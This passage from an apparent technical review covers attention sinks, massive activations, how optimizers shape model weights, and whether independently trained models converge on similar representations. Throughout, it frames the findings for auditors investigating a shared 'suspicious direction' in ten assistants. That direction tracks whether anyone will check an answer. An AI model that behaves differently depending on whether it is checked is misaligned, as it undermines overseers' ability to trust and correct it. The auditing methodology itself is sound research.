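where η is the learning rate. If the gradient stays at 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far, while Adam moves both equally far. This rescaling applies to each stored number separately, so Adam would take different steps if someone rotated the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional, since they had reached it by elimination. A later blog post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a model with 12 million weights had no favoured channels when trained with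 plain gradient descent.

Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers in models with 130 million weights that already used softmax-1. Kurtosis was 140 using Adam and 5 using gradient descent with momentum, though the model trained with momentum needed eight times as much training. They also designed OrthoAdam, which applies a random rotation to the gradients, computes Adam's update from the rotated gradients, and rotates the result back. OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with almost no loss of performance.

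They then tried each change alone and both together on two architectures, again with 130 million weights.

| Architecture | Change | First token gets the largest weight | Largest activation at the first token (average over layers) | Kurtosis at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 53% | 7,018 | 142 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 2% | 1,134 | 144 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 42% | 4,285 | 20 |
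| GPT-2 | Both | 2% | 318 | 7 |
| Llama 2 | None | 11% | 4,623 | 170 |
| Llama 2 | Softmax-1 | 2% | 1,340 | 181 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 10% | 4,686 | 170 |
| Llama 2 | Both | 2% | 161 | 7 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two anomalies are unrelated and need separate remedies. The GPT-2 results largely support this, but the Llama results fit it less well. In Llama, changing only softmax or only Adam did not reduce the kurtosis at other tokens, while changing both nearly removed it. A researcher who tested one change at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither softmax nor Adam contributed to it.

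LayerNorm is a similar case. Elhage and colleagues ruled it out as the cause because the large values remained without it. But when Kaul and colleagues combined softmax-1 and OrthoAdam with ordinary LayerNorm, kurtosis was 188, compared with 3.0 when the normalisation treated all channels alike. LayerNorm isn't needed to produce the anomaly when the model is trained with Adam, but it can apparently help sustain the anomaly when Adam's bias toward single channels is removed. If several components can each produce an anomaly, removing one may have no effect.

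The combined changes also worked in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first token got the largest attention weight in 3% of cases instead of 65%, and its largest activation fell from 56,798 to 182. According to McClendon and colleagues, Park and colleagues have since trained a model of the same size on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid favoured channels, and the model lacked the usual large activations.

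### Removing one anomaly and leaving the other

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two anomalies are connected. In trained Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add huge values to a few channels. Later blocks add comparatively little, so the values persist until a block near the end cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the fourth of 64 blocks and disappear at the 62nd.

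A normalisation step rescales each token's list of channel values before every block. In a model with four channels, the lists (3000, 1, −2, 1) and (2500, −3, 1, 2) both become almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). The next block therefore receives nearly the same input from both tokens, and its heads can direct unneeded attention to tokens with this input.

Massive activations could easily mislead auditors. If they read a model's activations at a full stop or line break, one or two channels may account for nearly all of the vector's magnitude. Activations from unrelated prompts would then have a cosine similarity close to 1, for the same reason that unrelated LayerNorm weights did in the Solar dispute. The auditors of the ten assistants should therefore check that their direction remains when they exclude the massive channels.

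Sun and colleagues tested whether the sinks disappear along with the massive activations, as one might expect from this mechanism. They repeatedly trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The table shows the share of heads with a sink, the largest activation and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss (lower is better).

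| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for attention's queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each channel separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training loss counted only from token 1,024 on | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
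| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |

Three changes to normalisation reduced the largest activation by 86% to 98%, but the share of heads with a sink hardly fell and in one case rose. Leaving the early tokens out of the training loss made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Perplexity was about the same in all four cases, so damage to the model can't explain the differences. Massive activations and sinks usually occur in the same models, and even at the same token, but each can exist without the other. If ten auditors had found both in all ten assistants, they would have had good reason to suspect a single cause, but they would have been at least partly wrong.

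The experiments also show that finding where an anomaly arises is not the same as finding its cause. In Llama 2, the massive activations come from a feed-forward block with a design called SwiGLU, which can multiply a signal by itself. When Sun and colleagues used an older design instead, the largest activation was still 3,369. Even a model without feed-forward blocks reached 637 by building the values up gradually over many layers.

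All these models used AdamW, a variant of Adam, yet changing the normalisation nearly removed the very large activations. Adam alone is therefore not enough to produce them. *S2D* (2026) calls their extreme size mainly an artefact of the optimizer. That may be true of the standard architecture, but the experiments suggest that the size depends on the optimizer and the normalisation together.

### Gates and other ways to switch off a head

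If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a direct off switch should make sinks unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding gates that scale the heads' outputs by a number computed from the current activations. With a separate gate for each head, only 6.4% of heads had a sink, and the largest activation was 186. A single gate for all heads reduced the largest activation to 316 but left sinks in 31.2% of heads. Gates that did not depend on the input left both the sinks and the massive activations mostly in place.

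Qiu and colleagues had earlier found similar results in a model with 15 billion weights, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. Giving each head its own gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A single gate shared by all heads also shrank the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Two groups using different models have therefore found that massive activations can be reduced without removing the attention sink.

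Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax with a function that can give every token a weight of exactly zero. In models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, no heads then had a sink. But the larger model became worse at its tasks, with accuracy on a set of easy science questions falling from 73% to 69%. Zuhri and colleagues also show how much the sink rate depends on the cut-off used to define a sink. In the larger softmax model, 42% of heads put an average weight above 0.2 on the first token, but only 15% put more than 0.3 on it. Investigators can compare sink rates from different audits only if the audits used the same cut-off.

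Some developers have already changed this part of their models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses a variant of softmax with an adjustable extra term in the denominator. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has gates in its ordinary attention layers and uses a different kind of attention in most of its other layers. In short training runs by Zuhri and colleagues, the GPT-OSS variant reduced the share of heads with a sink from 35% to 9%, and gates reduced it to 2%. Models like these are useful controls because a trait that depends on sinks should be weak or absent in them, even if they were trained on much the same web text as other models.

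### Whether sinks are necessary

Ran-Milo proved that a model with softmax attention needs a sink for certain tasks. In the task he studied, each text contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens seen so far, excluding the first, which carries no information. It must output zero everywhere else.

Suppose the model is at an ordinary token and a head puts weight α on the first token and 1 − α on a token x. The head passes on a transformed version of x, written Vx. If the first token contributes nothing, the output is

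(1 − α) Vx

This must be zero, so either α is close to 1, which is a sink, or Vx is close to zero for nearly every x. Vx can't always be close to zero, because the head would then have nothing to average when the trigger came. The full proof shows that a one-layer model with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every ordinary position. For deeper models, it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink by using attention weights that don't have to sum to one.

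Such sinks are a special kind of convergent learning, because the models converge on a consequence of a shared component rather than on a feature of the world. Finding sinks in two softmax models is therefore almost no evidence about common descent. However, the proof covers an artificial task and doesn't show how many of the sinks in a commercial model are necessary.

A rival explanation is that training produces sinks even where no task requires them. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proves that gradient training moves nearly all of a simplified head's attention weight to one token, even though many other sets of weights would work equally well. A token with a slightly larger weight receives larger updates, which increase its weight further.

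Both explanations involve softmax, so replacing softmax can't show which is right. Changing what the model has to learn is more informative. Sun and colleagues kept softmax and removed most sinks by leaving early tokens out of the loss. They argue that sinks help a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, which is less useful if the model trains only on predictions with a long context. Rizwan and colleagues also removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective. So softmax and gradient training don't always produce strong sinks. The tendency that Varre and colleagues found could still strengthen sinks that the task encourages.

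Gates did not have their usual effect in Rizwan and colleagues' models, which had only about a million weights. An auditor who used models this small to check whether gates remove sinks would have reached the wrong conclusion.

### What sets the size, and which channels match

McClendon and colleagues studied why massive activations stop growing. After each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction. A massive activation can keep its size only if training strengthens the weights that produce it as fast as decay shrinks them. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients were about a hundred times too weak to offset the decay, but Adam's division by √v amplifies a small, steady gradient enough to do so. This mechanism is a more specific reason to suspect Adam than ruling out other causes.

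To test the role of weight decay, they continued training a model from a point near its peak. The typical activation shrank by 11% with decay, even at a constant learning rate, but kept growing without it. Across settings, the peak of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. These experiments used a model with 51 million weights, but Sun and colleagues found a consistent result at 7 billion, where the largest activation tripled without decay. Two models could therefore have massive activations of very different sizes just because their developers chose different decay settings.

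The position of the large values is a more promising clue to descent. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The three strongest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the version they followed through training, the strongest channels had settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Nearly every model has such channels, but their indices vary from run to run, as the numbering of hidden units does.

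If every channel were equally likely to become the strongest, two independent models with 1,000 channels would have the same strongest channel one time in 1,000. A developer could check this with a few prompts and reveal only a handful of numbers. But the channels may not be equally likely. Two runs of the 51-million-weight model shared channel 399 among their top three, and if all channels were equally likely, the chance of any overlap with at least 400 channels would be only about 2%. Before using these numbers as a fingerprint, investigators would have to measure how often they match in unrelated models and how often they stay the same after further training.

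### Recognising an optimizer from finished weights

If the optimizer affects a model's internals, knowing which one a developer used would help investigators choose fair control models or test whether an anomaly depends on the optimizer. A match between two systems would prove little by itself, since *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 leading language models and every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

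Muon is a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each update about equally strong in every direction it acts on. Finished weights show traces of this. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, its stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, because one direction dominates. The stable rank is 3 if all three values are 5.

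Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 on the same text separately with AdamW and Muon. The average stable rank was 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon, and the AdamW model's activations were more concentrated in a few channels. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also found a higher stable rank with Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found nearly equal singular values with Muon and uneven ones with Adam.

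A shared optimizer could therefore make unrelated models look more alike in lineage tests that use singular values, such as SELF.

The reverse inference, from a spectrum to an optimizer, is much less certain. Investigators examining a commercial model don't have an otherwise identical model trained with the other optimizer, and the model's stable rank may also depend on its width, weight decay and length of training. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) shows how a plausible sign of Muon can fail in released models. Many large models send each token to a few "experts", small networks chosen by score, and add a correction to the scores to spread the work evenly. In some layers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, all trained with Muon, the correction excluded the top-scoring expert for most tokens. This almost never happened in DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with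 AdamW, or in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained with Muon, so the sign may reflect other choices by the developers of these five models.

Fine-tuning a model with each optimizer and comparing benchmark scores would be an unreliable way to identify the optimizer used in pretraining. Liu and colleagues did find that models forgot less when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. However, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that Muon gave better average results than AdamW in five of six settings with Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Llama 2's pretraining used AdamW.

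Researchers have inferred training settings from the weights of small image classifiers. In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 classifiers with randomly chosen settings, including three optimizers (Adam, RMSProp and gradient descent with momentum). They then trained other networks to infer the settings from the weights. Among models with the same architecture, these networks inferred five of six settings fairly accurately, including the optimizer and the dataset, but not the batch size. Simple statistics for each layer worked nearly as well. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical model, contained useful information. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) found that simple regressions on weights could partly recover measures of how training had gone.

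No published test appears to identify a large language model's optimizer from its weights, and the results from image models may not carry over. Eilertsen and colleagues found most of the evidence about the optimizer in the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Llama models have no biases in their feed-forward blocks. According to *Adam symmetry theorem*, when a model trained with Muon has biases, its developer trains them with AdamW, so they might make the model look like one trained with Adam.

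A larger obstacle is the lack of independent examples. Eilertsen and colleagues had thousands of models in which the optimizer varied independently of everything else. Only a few developers train large language models from scratch, and each tends to reuse its own data, architecture and optimizer. A classifier trained on their releases could learn to recognise models made by Moonshot instead of models trained with Muon. To guard against this, researchers could train many smaller language models with the optimizer assigned at random, then test the classifier on models from developers it has never seen.

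## Similar representations in independently trained models

Some researchers think convergent learning would make capable models resemble each other even if their developers shared no ingredients. If they are right, the ten assistants could each have formed the suspicious direction independently, because modeling human writing well requires tracking whether anyone will check an answer.

### Matching single units

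Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights. Each classified about 59% of test images correctly. For each unit in one network, the researchers found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations had the highest correlation with its own. That correlation was above 0.5 for 83% of units in the first layer, but for only 8% in the fourth.

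When a unit in one network has no match in the other, the other network may still have the feature. Both networks may cover the same range of patterns but divide it differently, for instance with six units for faces in one and five in the other. In the first layer, Li and colleagues could predict a unit's activation fairly well from about five units in the other network. Their predictions for the deeper layers were poor, so they couldn't tell whether those layers had learned different features or the method was too weak.

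Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons (hidden units in the feed-forward blocks) across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Using 100 million tokens of text, they measured each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. With so many neurons to compare, some correlation is expected by chance, so they also measured each neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its highest correlation with real neurons, averaged over the other models, exceeded its average for random mixtures by more than 0.5. A neuron with averages of 0.80 and 0.25 would qualify.

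*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) and 4.2% of those in GPT-2 Small were universal, meaning that they activated on similar inputs across independently trained copies of the model. Many had clear roles, such as responding to medical text or making years between 1700 and 2050 less likely as the next token. A few controlled how much attention a head gives the first token, which is the usual attention sink. Disabling universal neurons significantly raised a model's loss, so they affect its predictions.

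Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same to make shared neurons as likely as possible, so models that differ in more than the random seed should share even fewer. This limit applies only to single neurons, and many features are spread over several.

### Matching features

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired the features of two models by how strongly their activations correlated on the same tokens. They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs whose top-activating tokens had no word in common. They then tested whether the remaining features' directions were arranged similarly in both models.

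For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, a similarity measure that allows for rotation gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The matched features therefore have a related layout, but typically only about a fifth of the pairs remained after filtering. The models also had the same tokenizer and mostly came from the same family, so they may have shared training documents and a training recipe.

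The method finds limited overlap even when a model is compared with itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds and found only 30% of the features in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the useful signal. The others often come from a shared set of directions that each autoencoder divides up differently, as in the example of the face units.

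*SharedSAE* avoids this problem by using a single dictionary for four models. When active features were selected separately for each model, the correlation in feature strength across models was 1.8 times that of matched features from separate autoencoders. These models have different tokenizers and architectures, so they are more independent than Lan and colleagues' pairs. However, training rewards the dictionary for reconstructing one model's activations from another's, which causes some of the agreement.

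### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim, proposing that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a capable model of either should recover the reality that produced them.

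Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models.

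"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why independently trained models might develop similar representations. A representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations are possible. Larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions over complicated ones.

They also give a mathematical argument for a simplified world in which every picture or sentence fully identifies the event behind it. Some models learn by telling apart observations that occur together from those that don't. In such a world, these models end up with a similarity between a and b equal, up to a constant, to

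ln [P(a and b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If red and orange occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is ln 4, or about 1.4. Pictures and sentences come from the same events, so image and language models arrive at the same number. To illustrate this, the researchers arranged colours by how often they appear close together in photographs, and again by how language models represent their names. The two maps looked roughly alike, and both resembled a standard map of human colour perception.

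Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the agreement, as they would expect.

### Two ways to measure similarity

Both common measures start from the kind of similarity table that REEF makes for each model, here called K and L, with an entry for every pair of inputs i and j. REEF's score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the whole of both tables after centring:

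CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Nearest-neighbour overlap considers only each input's k closest neighbours. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of neighbours in the two models, the score is the average over all inputs of

(number of inputs in both A(i) and B(i)) / k

Suppose each model represents six words by a single number.

| | cat | dog | car | bus | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
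| Model B | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models (for "cat" it is "dog"), so with k = 1 the overlap is 1. CKA is only 0.24. With one number per word, CKA is the square of the correlation between the rows, which is −0.49. The two measures differ because the models group the same words together but arrange the groups very differently.

Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours. Their vision and language models reached an overlap of at most 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement. They first tried CKA but found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This argument is reasonable, but choosing a measure after seeing which one shows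 a trend makes a positive result easier to get.

### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on similarity measures such as CKA even if their representations have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. If two models of width d produce noise on n inputs, their CKA is about d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for models of width 1,024 and 0.8 for models of width 4,096. Neighbour overlap is much less affected, because its chance level, k / (n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on width.

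The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score rises by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues calibrate the final score in four steps:

1. They compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
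2. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest similarity.
3. They repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their simulations) and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. They report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.55 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.50, while a large one has a CKA of 0.82 and a threshold of 0.80. Both have a calibrated score of 0.10, so the apparent increase in similarity is due entirely to model size.

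The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' procedure. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic rise with size. Other global measures also lost their trend. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances to those neighbours.

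Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs they represent as near each other. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since models with the same overall geometry would also place the same inputs near each other.

Calibrating by shuffling the captions shows how high two models would score if they didn't respond to the same inputs in related ways. Models with a common ancestor, teacher or training set would also beat that baseline, so a high calibrated score doesn't show auditors that the models converged independently. The exact test for shared weights can detect descent because it shuffles a model's hidden units instead.

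### Replies and further tests

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) treat global convergence as an open question because they find that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA uses the size of each similarity, while neighbour overlap uses only which inputs are closest. The contrast between the two measures therefore isn't only one between global and local structure.

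*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers another explanation for the effect of width. It suggests that a model represents an object roughly as a sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes. A wider model has more room for these directions, so they interfere less and its representation reflects the attributes more accurately. Some of the similarity between wide models would then be real. This challenges Gröger and colleagues' explanation more than their method, because the shuffled baseline uses the models' actual activations and doesn't assume that those activations resemble noise.

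The same idea could explain why models can match on which objects are neighbours even when the distances between objects differ. Two objects that share many attributes, such as a cat and a dog, will be close in any good model. How far a cat is from a bus depends on how much weight a model gives each attribute, which varies with its training. To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract attributes from 30 representations produced by text, image and combined models. The extracted features usually had higher neighbour overlap than the original activations, especially between text and images. Subtracting each model's average activation also increased agreement for every pair.

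They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than rare ones. They suggest that a model estimates a word's attributes more accurately the more often the word appears in its training data. But common words are common in every developer's data, so the result is consistent with both independent convergence and learning from the same documents. The models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters.

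Researchers also disagree about whether newer models keep converging. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that for recent language models, agreement with vision models levels off as reasoning scores improve. Text and image models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but much less on the finer order within a category. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that convergence does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though text and image models still agree much less than models of the same kind.

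Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large models become. This result would rule out the strong form of the hypothesis, in which all models converge to a single endpoint, but not a weak form in which they share rough categories.

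### Agreement on problems that models fail

If models converge because they represent reality well, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested this with 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. In the main analysis, which covered 14 of the models, similarity was higher on the problems that most models failed. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584).

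The CKA values are hard to interpret by themselves because each group contained only about 200 problems and the models are thousands of activations wide, so pure noise could score around 0.9. The overlaps are far above their chance level of about 0.025, so the similarity is real, and the two groups are close enough in size that chance can't explain the difference between them. The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

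Their control with untrained models matters more for the auditors. Versions of the models with random weights had a higher average CKA than the trained versions (0.864 compared with 0.612) and higher neighbour overlap (0.592 compared with 0.435). Much of the similarity between language models can therefore arise without learning, perhaps because even a random network produces similar activations for prompts that share words. Trained models may still share something that untrained ones lack, such as sensitivity to meaning, but auditors can't detect it from a raw similarity score.

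Similar representations also did not lead to similar answers. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered the same way (0.906). Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to tell from one model's activations whether that model's answer was right, and applied it to other models. The classifier was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions it relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions, depending on the problems tested. The auditors should therefore check whether removing the suspicious direction changes what each assistant does. If it doesn't, the assistants may share a representation without sharing a behaviour.

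### What an independent comparison would require

Convergence is the hardest cause to establish because it has no distinctive evidence. Models that share starting weights have matching raw coordinates, models with a common teacher share its style, and models trained on the same document can repeat its arbitrary errors. Investigators can show convergence only by ruling out every shared ingredient. Changing only the random seed isn't enough, since the common data or architecture could still produce the match. The models need to differ in data, architecture and seed together, and most published comparisons don't vary all three.

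| Comparison | Training data | Architecture | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, image classifiers | Same | Same | 83% of units matched in the first layer, 8% in the fourth |
| Gurnee and colleagues, GPT-2 models | Same | Same | 1.3% of neurons in Medium, 4.2% in Small |
| Lan and colleagues, Gemma 2 models | From one developer | One family, two sizes | 0.70 for the features kept, 0.009 for random pairs |
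| *SharedSAE*, models from four developers | Probably overlapping web text | Different transformer designs | Correlations 1.8 times those of separately trained features |
| Huh and colleagues, vision and language models | Images or text | Different transformer designs | At most 0.16; about 0.01 by chance |

The comparison between vision and language models comes closest to comparing independently trained models, since the data, task, seed and part of the architecture all differ. But not all the vision models are independent of language. CLIP, which agreed most with the language models, learned from captions, and others learned from images that people had labelled with words. Only two of the model types, DINOv2 and MAE, learned from images alone, and Bangachev and colleagues note that MAE's agreement with other models was surprisingly low.

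Huh and colleagues also cite studies that vary other factors. Lenc and Vedaldi used a simple connecting layer to join part of a network trained on pictures of objects to part of another trained on pictures of places, and the combined network still worked well. Other studies found similarities between artificial networks and the brain, which shares neither weights nor training files with them. Even this evidence isn't fully independent. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware, which may make their models more alike.

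Shared web text is the obvious confounder for language models. Usama and Chang cite experiments by Li, Vu and colleagues that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations. The PolyPythia and DataDecide suites let researchers vary data and seed separately, but each suite uses one basic architecture. A stronger test would be to train models on collections with no documents in common, such as English web pages and Chinese books, and to use an architecture other than the transformer for half of the models.

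The auditors could run such a test on the suspicious direction. They would give every model the same prompts, translated where necessary, and check whether the direction becomes strong on the same ones in each model. They could estimate how much agreement to expect by chance by shuffling the prompts, and how much comes from the prompts and architecture by testing untrained copies of the models. If the direction appeared in every trained model and was clearer in the more capable ones, convergence would be a good explanation. If it didn't appear, the models might be too small to have learned it.

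Even a positive result would not rule out human authorship as a common source, because people wrote all the text. No choice of documents could separate a fact about the world from a trait that all the writers share.
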